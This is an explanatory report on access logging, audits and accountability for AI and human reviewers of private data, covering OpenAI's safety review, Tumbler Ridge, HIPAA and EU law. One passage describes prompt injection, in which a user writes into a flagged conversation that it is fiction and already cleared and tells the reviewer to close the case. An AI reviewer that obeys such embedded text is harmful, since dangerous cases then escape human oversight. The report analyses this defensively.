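# Audit and accountability when AI agents review sensitive user data

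## How flagged conversations are reviewed, and why reading them is recorded

Companies that run chatbots, email, messaging apps and health portals hold a great deal of private text, and they read some of it. They usually read a user's conversation with the service because a program has flagged it, meaning marked it as possibly harmful or against the rules. For a long time, employees or contractors read these flagged conversations, and the rules for reviewing them assume a human reader. Those rules cover who may open which conversations, how that access is recorded, who checks that access afterwards and what the user is told.

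AI models do a growing share of this work. An automated reviewer is an AI model or agent (a model that can take steps on its own, such as searching records or opening files) that reads flagged material and labels it, summarizes it, dismisses it or passes it on. Some companies use automated reviewers to sort flagged material before a person sees it, and Microsoft uses AI models in place of human reviewers for part of its abuse monitoring. Much of what makes human reviewers accountable, such as the fear of losing their job or having their name in a log, does not obviously apply to an AI model.

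### From flag to appeal

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the handling of violent content in enough detail to follow one conversation through the process. Suppose a user spends several evenings describing a shooting to ChatGPT. The user could be writing a screenplay or planning a real shooting.

OpenAI first uses several automated tools to scan what users write and how they behave. Classifiers are models that score text against a category such as violence. Reasoning models work through a passage step by step before giving a verdict. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, and blocklists catch items the company has ruled out in advance. The shooting conversation becomes a case if one of these tools flags it.

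Next comes triage, the sorting of flagged cases into those to dismiss, those to act on and those to pass to a person for a closer look. At OpenAI trained staff assess the flag in context, which means the conversation around it and the user's behavior over time. OpenAI's reason for using people is that software can pick up a signal and miss the intent. The company does not say how many possible flags its reasoning models discard before staff see anything, so the border between detection and triage is blurry. A model that scores the screenplay just under the threshold has in effect dismissed the case, and no person knows that there was one. (Triage goes wrong in both directions, at rates that depend heavily on how one measures them.)

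A limited subset of cases are read more closely. Investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the hard cases. OpenAI can then dismiss the case or ban the user, which may include closing the person's other accounts and trying to block new ones. It can also notify someone close to the user. For example, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert about possible acute distress, though they do not get the conversation. OpenAI says it goes to the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

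Outsiders can easily test only one part of this chain, the alerts to parents. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. The fault could lie in detecting the conversations, triaging them or sending the alerts, but nobody outside the company can tell which, because the test shows only whether an alert arrived.

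Some decisions no longer require human review. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company may pause an account after several chats end this way.

In the last step, users can appeal an enforcement decision, and OpenAI reviews the appeal to confirm the outcome. This helps users who know that something happened, such as those whose accounts were closed. But the screenwriter whose flag was dismissed after a reviewer read her pages has no decision to appeal, and OpenAI describes no notice that would tell her the pages were read.

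### What an access log is for

At every stage after the flag, a person or a program opens private text. OpenAI says that its human reviewers have limited access, work within secure systems and are under confidentiality requirements. The limit on access is a version of need-to-know, the rule that a reader may open only the data the task requires. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation in a violence case seems to have no reason to open the same user's chats about her divorce. The limit is less clear if the task includes judging patterns of behavior over time, because those chats may then seem relevant.

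An access log records who or what opened which data, when and for what stated reason. One entry might hold a staff number, a conversation number, a time, a case number and the words "violence flag." An audit is a later check of logs and decisions by someone other than the reviewer. Both are meant to serve accountability, which means that an identifiable person or organization has to give those entitled to ask an explanation of what happened, and faces consequences if that explanation does not withstand scrutiny. OpenAI mentions neither access logs nor audits in its April post, though it may well use both.

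Suppose an employee with access to stored chats has a former partner who uses the service. Knowing that the log will record his name next to a search for hers may deter him, but only if he believes somebody checks it. If he opens her chats anyway, an auditor can detect this by comparing the conversations he opened with the cases he was assigned. If a passage from her chats later appears on social media, the log narrows the suspects to those who opened the conversation, but it can't identify individuals who share a login. If she asks who has read her conversations, the company needs the log to answer accurately.

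That last purpose requires clearer entries, kept for longer, than the others do. A security team can use cryptic entries to catch a snooping employee, and may need them for only a few months. The woman in the example may ask years later, and she would learn nothing from an entry like "service account 12, batch job."

### Why users object to human readers

Many users would be surprised to learn that people read their conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. The contractors rated and criticized the chatbot's replies to improve its answers. Among other things, they trained it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. This was model evaluation, not a search for dangerous users, and it was separate from the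 safety review that OpenAI describes in its April post.

The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before the text reaches them, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. This is hard to avoid because people use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, and a long account of a marriage, an illness and a dispute at work can identify its writer even without a name. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analyzing what they wrote. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

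Users may worry about a stranger reading something intimate, and also about the review leading to a ban, a call to their parents or a visit from the police. Replacing the contractor with a machine greatly reduces the first worry but does not reduce the second. Project Lily also shows why an access log should include the stated reason for opening a conversation. An entry that records only that a contractor opened it would not distinguish a threat assessment from a rating exercise, and a user might accept one but object strongly to the other.

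### When the reader is an AI agent

Volume is as much a reason to use machine readers as privacy is. Cox put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million. If software flagged one conversation for one in 10,000 of them each week (a rate chosen only for illustration), there would be 90,000 conversations to read. At ten minutes each, that is 15,000 hours, or about 375 people reading full time. Copies of a model running in parallel could read them in a small fraction of the time, and could read each user's earlier conversations as well. Cost and fatigue used to limit how much a company read, regardless of its policy, but with machine readers the need-to-know rule has to set that limit alone.

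The speed of AI agents also makes improper access harder to detect. Auditors trying to catch a snooping employee look for unusual activity, such as a reviewer who opens 400 conversations in a day when colleagues open 40. An agent that opens 40,000 may be doing exactly what its operators asked. If their instructions were too broad, the agent will have finished reading the conversations by the time a person notices.

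An AI agent has no former partner or neighbors to be curious about, so most of the reason for deterrence doesn't apply to it. It still applies to the people who work with the agent. An employee who would never dare to open a conversation himself could ask the agent to summarize everything a certain user wrote in March. The log would show that the agent opened the files, but it wouldn't identify the employee unless it also recorded whose instruction the agent was carrying out.

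Inconsistency among human reviewers is a weakness, but it also makes them less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. One reviewer may misread sarcasm that a colleague would recognize. Copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to misread the same kinds of sentences, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. For attribution, the model version and its exact instructions matter much more than which copy handled the case.

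A user who suspects that an AI will review a conversation can also try to manipulate the review by writing in the conversation that the material is fiction, that a supervisor has already cleared it and that the reviewer should close the case. A person would probably find that suspicious, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it is judging as one stream of text, so it may do as the user asks. This is called prompt injection, and rules that assume a human reader cover nothing closely comparable.

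A human reviewer may read forty pages from a user in despair and write only "no action", but an automated reviewer typically writes a paragraph-long summary that is easy to forward. The summary can end up in a case file, a manager's inbox or a letter to the police without the pages that might have changed its meaning. The log on the original conversation would show that one agent opened it once, even if twenty people had read the most important part in the summary.

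### Tumbler Ridge and the record of a decision

An access log records that a conversation was read, but not what the company concluded from it or who reached that conclusion. That takes a separate record, and a case from British Columbia shows why it matters.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some read the posts as a sign of possible real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but judged that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral at the time, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical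 harm to others.

On February 10, 2026, the user, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in the town of Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) reported 27 wounded. She had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, and OpenAI discovered it only once her name was public.

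Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) confirmed that automated systems had detected the account, people had reviewed it, and OpenAI had banned it without making a referral. She also said that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria, so that a case could qualify even if the user never discussed a target, a means and a time. She wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

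O'Leary's letter dates the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago," which would be before the shooting. She does not say whether anyone then rechecked accounts that OpenAI had banned but not referred under the old criteria. A company can do that only if it has kept searchable records of its earlier decisions, including the account, the threshold applied and the reason for not referring it. An access log would not help much, since it could show only that a number of employees had opened the conversations in June.

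It also would not settle the dispute over who made the decision. The Journal's sources say leaders overrode worried staff, while Fortune (2026), summarizing the same story, says the staffers themselves decided against alerting police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), an NPR report, describes thirty lawsuits filed on September 2. They allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team's recommendation. At least one complaint makes the allegation against Lehane "on information and belief," meaning that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. British Columbia sued on September 21, also alleging that reviewers recommended telling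 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that leadership refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested any of these claims. An entry from June 2025 recording the recommendation, the name of the person who rejected it and the reason would settle most of the dispute.

Plaintiffs can demand such a record from the company that keeps it, and staff who know that may write less frankly. The legal stakes are high enough to tempt a company not to keep one. British Columbia's complaint relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling about a psychotherapist whose patient threatened someone. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) lists as untested whether a duty of that kind extends to an AI provider at all. OpenAI argued that it does not in a December 7 motion to dismiss, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*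 (2026) covers. Four days earlier, a federal judge had refused to keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed, though the handling of the complete chat logs was still undecided. The public will therefore be able to read much of what she wrote to ChatGPT, but the reasoning of the people who reviewed it in June 2025 is still disputed.

Outsiders know what they do about that month largely because employees argued, remembered the argument and talked to a reporter. If an automated reviewer had closed the case at triage, there would have been no argument, and the only record would be whatever the system logged at the time.

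### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI has since published one number about the outcome of these reviews, saying in an October 30 post that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists the missing details: the countries and agencies that received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, the total for any earlier quarter, and the number of users or conversations involved. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure.

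The number cannot show whether the looser criteria changed anything without a figure from an earlier quarter to compare it with. It also leaves out cases in which a reviewer recommended a referral and someone rejected the recommendation, which are the cases that matter most after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI does count carefully elsewhere, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 28 emergency requests, and 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation.

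OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who is accused of talking with ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo reports that the man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet. That puts the arrest around June 20, before the quarter in question began. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only what the man typed and none of ChatGPT's replies. A record of what OpenAI sent would show which parts of the conversation it shared.

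The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It has not committed to breaking referrals down by country or to counting bans. No outside body is responsible for requesting those figures. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only ones examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it." The Government of British Columbia (2026) has called for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds for AI companies.

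## US health records: the HIPAA rules on logging and limiting access

US hospitals have had to log access to electronic patient records, and check the logs, since about 2005. This is required by HIPAA, a 1996 law on health insurance and health data, and the regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote under it. HIPAA applies to health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and the contractors that handle patient data for any of these, known as business associates. It generally doesn't protect what a woman tells ChatGPT at home about her depression, but it would protect the same words typed into her hospital's portal.

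Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to summarize each patient's chart before an appointment. One patient is coming in about her knee, but her chart goes back twelve years and includes treatment for depression. Two sets of HIPAA regulations apply to the agent's work. The Security Rule covers electronic systems, including who can log in and what the hospital records about that access. The Privacy Rule limits how much of the chart a reader may use and gives the patient some right to know where her information went.

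### Logging the agent

The Security Rule's access control standard, 45 CFR 164.312(a), already covers software. The current text limits access to "those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights" (*Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). Access means the ability or the means to read, write, modify or communicate data, so the agent has access once its account can open charts, even if it hasn't opened one. Someone at the hospital has to grant that access.

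The requirement for unique user identification fits AI agents less well. A hospital must assign each user a unique name or number so that it can track who did what. HHS defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access," which leaves out software, even though the access control standard includes it. The safer reading is that every agent needs its own identifier. A hospital could argue that the user is the company that supplies the agent, and that one shared account for all of that company's software is enough. But then the log would not distinguish the agent that prepares clinic summaries from one that checks bills, which would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

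Section 164.312(b), on audit controls, requires hospitals to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold patient data. It covers activity by both nurses and programs, but it does not list what a log entry must contain. HHS asked for comments on this in 2010 and summarized about 170 replies in the Federal Register (2011). Most logs recorded at least the user, the patient record, the date and time, and the part of the record opened, but most systems did not automatically record the purpose. If a hospital's system still works this way, the agent's entry for the knee patient will show that an account opened her chart at 6:12 a.m., but not why or on whose instruction.

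Section 164.308 also requires organizations to have procedures to "regularly review" their logs. This could mean daily or quarterly, and HHS lets each organization take its size, its technology and the cost into account. A hospital must name a security official responsible for its procedures, but that official can apparently assign the review to anyone, including the team whose access the logs record, so HIPAA doesn't require an independent audit.

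The same section requires hospitals to discipline workforce members who break the security rules. Punishment won't deter an agent, but a hospital can discipline the employee who misconfigured or misused it, if the hospital can identify that person. The Security Rule does not clearly require logs to include the employee's name. It also sets no explicit retention period for log entries. Hospitals must keep required documentation for six years, but it is debatable whether raw logs count.

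### How much of the chart the agent may read

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, in section 164.502(b), requires a hospital that uses or discloses patient information to make reasonable efforts to limit it to the minimum needed for its purpose. NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises HHS on health data, notes that the standard has six exceptions. One covers disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, so a hospital can send a full chart to an outside surgeon. This exception does not cover the hospital's own use of the chart, even for treatment.

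Section 164.514(d), in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, sets out the detailed requirements for internal use. A hospital must identify the "persons or classes of persons" in its workforce who need access, and the categories of information each class needs. It must then make reasonable efforts to limit each class to those categories. HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a set of official answers, describes this as role-based access. For example, a billing clerk might see procedure codes but not psychiatric notes.

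Section 164.514(d)(2) doesn't cover AI agents, because it applies to the workforce, which HIPAA defines as employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons under the organization's direct control. A hospital could therefore comply with the letter of that section without listing the agent in its table of roles. But the hospital is using the information when its agent reads a chart, so the general minimum-necessary duty in section 164.502(b) still applies.

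The obvious solution is to give the agent the access rights of the staff it works for, but those rights are often too broad. An orthopedic nurse may be able to open nearly everything because nobody can predict what she will need during a night shift. She has time to open only a few pages per patient, but an agent with her rights would have no such limit, so the hospital has to write a narrower role for it. (Enforcing the narrower limits is a technical problem of its own.)

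A less prominent provision, section 164.514(d)(5), suits agents much better. It prohibits using an entire medical record unless the hospital has specifically justified that amount as reasonably necessary for the purpose. The rule applies to any use covered by the minimum necessary standard, regardless of who is reading. A hospital that loads whole charts into its summarizer should therefore be able to produce a justification. The justification is good before surgery, since a bad reaction to an anesthetic could be recorded anywhere in the chart. It is much weaker before a follow-up visit for a knee, and there is almost none if the agent is only confirming the patient's insurance.

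For some tasks, hospitals can fairly argue that the agent has to read the whole chart to find out what is relevant. But if regulators accepted this argument without limits, it would justify reading the whole chart for every task. A hospital could instead start the agent on the medication list and the last two years of records, and let it open older notes when it records a reason.

### Who answers for the agent

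If the hospital runs the agent on its own systems, the hospital is responsible for it. If a software company runs it, that company is a business associate, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines to include outsiders who receive patient information to perform functions such as data analysis, quality assurance or utilization review (checking whether care was appropriate). Under section 164.314, the company must agree by contract to follow the Security Rule, bind its subcontractors to the same terms and report security incidents to the hospital. The HITECH Act, a 2009 law on electronic health records, made business associates directly accountable to HHS for their own security.

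The company may send the chart to an AI provider whose model writes the summary. The provider is then usually the company's subcontractor, so the hospital doesn't need its own agreement with it. Each organization has to log activity in its own systems, but the Security Rule doesn't require them to use a common case number or combine their logs. The hospital's log might show that the software company's account opened the chart at 6:12. The company's log might identify the agent and its task, and the provider's might show only that a request arrived, so an investigator would need all three logs to reconstruct a single reading of the chart.

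HIPAA's penalty rules also make a hospital liable for violations by its "agents," in the older legal sense of employees or contractors who act on its behalf. HHS can fine only an organization or a person, not a program. A hospital therefore can't defend itself by blaming the model, though it may well dispute with the software company which of them was at fault.

### What the patient can find out

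After the appointment, the patient may wonder who has read about her depression. Section 164.528 of the HIPAA rules gives her a right to an accounting of disclosures. *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) says the accounting covers the past six years and lists each disclosure's date, recipient, content and purpose. The hospital has 60 days to provide it and can extend the deadline once by 30 days. The first accounting in any twelve months is free.

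The accounting will probably disappoint the patient because it covers only disclosures, which are releases of information outside the organization that holds it. It leaves out everyone who opened her chart inside the hospital, including anyone who had no good reason to. It also omits disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, a broad category that includes quality review and general administration. A contractor's summarizing agent would normally be working for one of these purposes, so the agent would not appear on her list whether the hospital ran it or sent the chart to a contractor. A disclosure to the police generally would appear, though the police can have the hospital withhold that entry for a time.

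Hospitals told HHS in 2010 that some patients had withdrawn their requests for an accounting when they learned that it would not include improper access by staff. Requests were rare. Of the organizations that replied to HHS, almost 30 had never received one, and more than 90 had received fewer than 20 since 2003. People have little reason to request a list that leaves out what they most want to know, though the low numbers could also mean that patients aren't interested.

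### The access report of 2011

Congress tried to close part of the gap with the HITECH Act, which gave patients a right to learn of disclosures made through an electronic health record in the previous three years, even those for treatment, payment or operations. In May 2011 HHS went further and proposed a right to an access report, which would have named everyone who had opened a patient's electronic records, inside the hospital or out.

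The report would have listed each time someone opened the records, with the date, the time and the person's name, or an organization's name if the person's was unavailable. It would also have described what the user opened and did, if the system recorded that. HHS published a sample entry in the Federal Register showing that Andrew John viewed the record on October 10, 2011, at 2:30 p.m. It would not have accepted the coded string "201110101430JOHNANDREW3" as understandable. A hospital would have had 30 days to produce the report, with one possible 30-day extension, and would have had to collect entries from its business associates too. A patient could have limited the request to one person, such as a relative who worked at the hospital.

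HHS expected the cost to be modest because the Security Rule already required the logs. It also thought that naming every reader might be easier than naming only outside readers, since most hospitals had reported that their systems could not tell inside and outside readers apart.

The American Hospital Association (2011), writing for more than 5,000 hospitals and other organizations, objected to HHS's proposed access report. IAPP's *AHA Wants HIPAA Access Provision Withdrawn* (2011) quotes the association as calling the report "misguided" and saying that it did not properly balance patients' privacy against the burden on hospitals. Hospitals also argued that HHS had exceeded what Congress asked for. Records managers warned that a list of employees' names could help stalkers target staff, as Nicastro reported in *AHIMA* (2011).

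The American College of Physicians (2011) cited an estimate that more than 150 people may legitimately need to open a patient's chart during one hospital stay. A patient who received a report listing 150 unfamiliar names would understandably call to ask who they were, and someone would have to answer. The college objected largely to doing the work by hand, and thought the report could be straightforward if software generated it and patients could read it in an online portal.

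The argument about cost suggests that some hospitals were not reviewing their logs properly, since it is hard to see how a hospital could do so if it could not find out who had opened a patient's chart. But a large hospital may keep patient data in dozens of systems with separate logs, and combining them takes real work even if each log is in good order.

HHS never finalized the proposal. In its *Request for Information on Modifying HIPAA Rules To Improve Coordinated Care* (2018), HHS acknowledged that commenters had "overwhelmingly opposed" the access report and that a 2013 public hearing had raised similar concerns. HHS had come to agree that the report would burden hospitals without giving patients meaningful information, and said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

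Even if HHS had adopted the access report, it would have been little help with AI agents. When one of a hospital's systems drew data from another, HHS would have let the report list the hospital as the reader. HHS wanted to spare hospitals the work of describing each exchange, and suspected that patients would have limited interest in them. That was reasonable when the typical exchange was a laboratory system sending a blood test result to the chart. But the knee patient's report would have shown only that her hospital opened her chart at 6:12 a.m., without identifying the AI agent.

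The proposal also left out the purpose of each access, because HHS reasoned that entering a reason every time they opened a record would slow staff down. Recording the purpose is easier with agents, since an agent begins with an instruction that software can copy into the log without delaying anyone. Naming an agent in the entry also removes most of the worry about stalkers, unless the entry also names the employee who gave the instruction.

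### Three cases of improper access

HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, has penalized hospitals several times for failing to control or monitor access. In February 2017, Memorial Healthcare System in Florida agreed to pay $5.5 million after improper access to the information of 115,143 people. Somebody had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012, reaching the records of 80,000 of them. Memorial had identified this risk in several assessments since 2007 but had not regularly reviewed the activity of users at affiliated practices.

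A login from a former employee's account looks normal in a log unless someone checks whether that person still works at the hospital. Agents' accounts are also prone to being left open. A hospital might try a summarizing tool for three months and drop it, and nobody may remember to close its account because no employee's departure has prompted a manager to fill in a form.

Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State agreed in June 2023 to pay $240,000 after 23 security guards in its emergency department used their own logins to open the records of 419 people without a work-related reason. The hospital reported the breach itself and could count both the guards and the patients, so the individual logins seem to have recorded what happened. The failure was in access limits more than in logging, because the guards could open medical records they didn't need for their work.

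Montefiore Medical Center in New York paid $4.75 million in 2024 after the Office for Civil Rights found, among other failures, that it had not adequately monitored activity in its systems. In May 2015 the police told the hospital they had evidence that one patient's information had been stolen. The hospital then discovered that an employee had stolen the records of 12,517 patients in 2013 and sold them to identity thieves. An effective review of system activity might have caught the employee that year, in time to prevent some of the harm.

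### Software that looks for snooping

No privacy office can read a large hospital's access logs line by line, so many hospitals use software to select suspicious entries. Simple programs apply rules that might flag an employee who opens the chart of a colleague, a celebrity, or someone with the same surname or home address. More complex programs learn which access is usual for each job and flag departures from it. A privacy officer then investigates and often finds an innocent explanation, such as a nurse treating a neighbor.

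A third method looks for a reason for each access. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, matched log entries with other hospital data, such as appointments, that would explain why an employee had opened a particular chart. They could explain more than 94 percent of the entries in a log from the University of Michigan Health System. This leaves far fewer entries to review, but a hypothetical hospital with a million entries a week could still have almost 60,000 unexplained. Most of those would probably be legitimate too, because hospitals don't record every reason for opening a chart. An appointment also doesn't prove that the employee opened only the information relevant to it.

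Detecting unauthorized access changes how people behave if someone follows up. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports on hospital employees whom a monitoring system had caught opening records without authorization. About 2 percent of those who received a warning email did it again, compared with 40 percent of those who received none. The warning's effect depends on the recipient caring about being noticed, so if an agent had opened the records, the hospital would have to warn whoever gives the agent its instructions.

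Rules about surnames and addresses don't help in auditing agents, and there is nothing to compare an agent with if it is the only one doing the job. Matching log entries with reasons for access should work better for agents than it does for people. Every chart that the summarizing agent opens should belong to a patient with an upcoming appointment, so the privacy office can treat any exception as an error or misuse. The office would still need a separate check on how much of each chart the agent read.

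### Changes under way

In January 2025, HHS proposed the first major revision of the Security Rule since 2013. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) lists the proposal's main requirements. Hospitals would have to keep an inventory of their technology, audit their compliance at least once a year, and get annual written verification that business associates have certain safeguards in place. They would also no longer be able to treat some of the rule's specifications as "addressable," which now lets them adopt an alternative if they document why. None of the listed changes would require logs to record the purpose of each access.

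HHS had planned to finish the revision in May 2026 but now projects July 2027, and has reclassified it as a long-term action. That label means an agency expects to take no regulatory step in the next twelve months, according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of aging-services providers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicts that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Until the revision is final, the existing text applies, including its vague duty to review logs "regularly."

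In the preamble to the 2025 proposal, HHS wrote that HIPAA protects patient information that a covered organization maintains in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data. It also expected organizations to include AI tools that handle patient information in their inventories and risk assessments. This guidance confirms that HIPAA applies to a hospital's AI tools, but it doesn't specify how to define an agent's access role or what the agent's log entries should contain.

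HHS has moved faster on the Privacy Rule. It published a final revision on November 19, 2026, and hospitals have until July 19, 2027, to comply, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026). Under the revision, hospitals must give patients their own records within 15 days instead of 30. The knee patient will get her chart sooner, but it won't include a record of who has read it.

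HHS's summary of its plans for that revision, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, does not mention the accounting of disclosures. Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* (2026) does not include a rule on the subject among the health privacy rules it highlights for 2026, seventeen years after Congress told HHS to write one.

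## European law on who has consulted a person's data

If the knee patient lived in Madrid, she could ask her hospital when and why its agent had read her chart, and the hospital would normally have to tell her. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR covers almost every organization that handles personal data in the EU, as well as foreign companies that offer services there, so a ChatGPT user in Madrid has the same right. It does not explicitly require companies to log every reading of a file. Courts and regulators have inferred the purpose of such logs from more general duties, mostly in disputes about employees who opened someone's record.

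### Duties that apply to any reader

Article 4 of the GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, "whether or not by automated means," and lists consultation as an example. A model that reads a flagged conversation is therefore processing it, even if the model dismisses the case and no person sees the text. The definition doesn't depend on how far reading by a machine intrudes on privacy, a question judges have had to consider in state surveillance cases.

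The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. Article 5 requires data minimisation, which means the controller may use only the data its purpose calls for, much like a need-to-know rule. The controller must also follow the GDPR's other principles in that article and be able to demonstrate that it follows them all. A company that can't show why its automated reviewer opened a user's old conversations risks breaching this rule, even if it had a good reason.

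The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) thinks these duties barely change when a machine does the work. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) gives the example of a business trip that an office assistant, a travel agency or an AI agent could book using the same calendar and websites. The analysis of purpose and necessary data is the same for all three. In another example, the task is to check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. Asking the organizer about that one name is better than downloading the whole list, whether a person or an agent does it. An automated reviewer checking a threat against a school could likewise search the user's history for the school's name before loading three years of chats.

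Articles 29 and 32 fit agents less well because they allow people who work for the controller to process data only on the controller's instructions, and an agent is not a person. The AEPD treats an agent as a means the controller has chosen, so the controller is responsible for what the agent does. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, took the same view in a January 2026 report. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the ICO's statement that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility." Finding the responsible organization can still be hard. WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* notes that when several companies supply parts of one system, it can be unclear which of them is the controller and which are processors (companies that handle data on a controller's behalf).

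The word "person" matters in cases of prompt injection. A human reviewer who closed a case by following a note in the conversation would be taking instructions from the wrong party. An agent that does the same has no legal duty to break, so the dispute would be about whether the company had adequate security. The AEPD offers a rough test for this, the Rule of 2, under which an agent should not combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive information and the power to act without human supervision. An automated reviewer can't avoid the first two, because users write the text it reads and much of that text is private, so it should not be able to ban an account without a person's approval.

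### A missing log in Finland

Long before the GDPR, a Finnish nurse lost a lawsuit because her hospital had not kept a proper access log. Her complaint led to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *I v. Finland* (2008). The court, which is not part of the EU, enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private life.

The nurse worked in the eye clinic of a public hospital, and the hospital's infectious diseases clinic was treating her for HIV. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew. At the time, staff could freely open the patient register, which included diagnoses. In 1996 she asked the county authorities to find out who had opened her record, but the hospital could not tell them. Its system listed only the five most recent consultations, by department and not by person, and deleted the list once the file went back to the archive.

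A Finnish appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks but ruled against her because she had no firm evidence that anyone had opened the record unlawfully. It also ordered her to pay the other side's legal costs. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Finland had violated Article 8. The Court objected that she had been required to prove something that the hospital's poor records had made so hard to prove. She would have been in a better position if the hospital had limited access to the staff treating her or kept a log of everyone who opened her file. Finland had to pay her about €33,800, most of it for legal costs.

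The judgment calls for "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access" in the first place, so a log alone is not enough. The Finnish government had argued that a hospital can't verify every request in advance, because doctors often need records immediately. That argument is fair for doctors but much weaker for automated reviewers. A program can check that a conversation belongs to an open case before it releases the text, and the delay would be too short to matter.

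The Convention binds states, so a user could not sue a private chatbot company at the European Court of Human Rights. She could argue there that her country's law had failed to protect her, because the court expects states to secure respect for private life between private parties too.

### A log that nobody checked

In 2018 HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, found that 197 employees had opened the record of one well-known Dutch person. It first concluded that 100 of them had done so improperly, and later lowered the number to 85. Unlike the Finnish hospital, Haga logged every action in its patient records, but it hardly ever checked the log.

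In its *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the hospital €460,000. The authority relied on Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires security appropriate to the risk, and faulted the hospital for neglecting its logs and for letting staff log in with only a password. A court reduced the fine to €350,000 in 2021, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Haga Hospital* entry.

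From January to October 2018, Haga checked the log of the celebrity's file on its own initiative and the logs of six other files because patients or employees asked. It planned to check six randomly chosen files a year from then on. The work was slow because someone had to decide line by line whether each reader belonged to the team treating that patient. The hospital roughly estimated that the first steps took eight hours per file and were a third to a half of the work, which implies a total of 16 to 24 hours per file.

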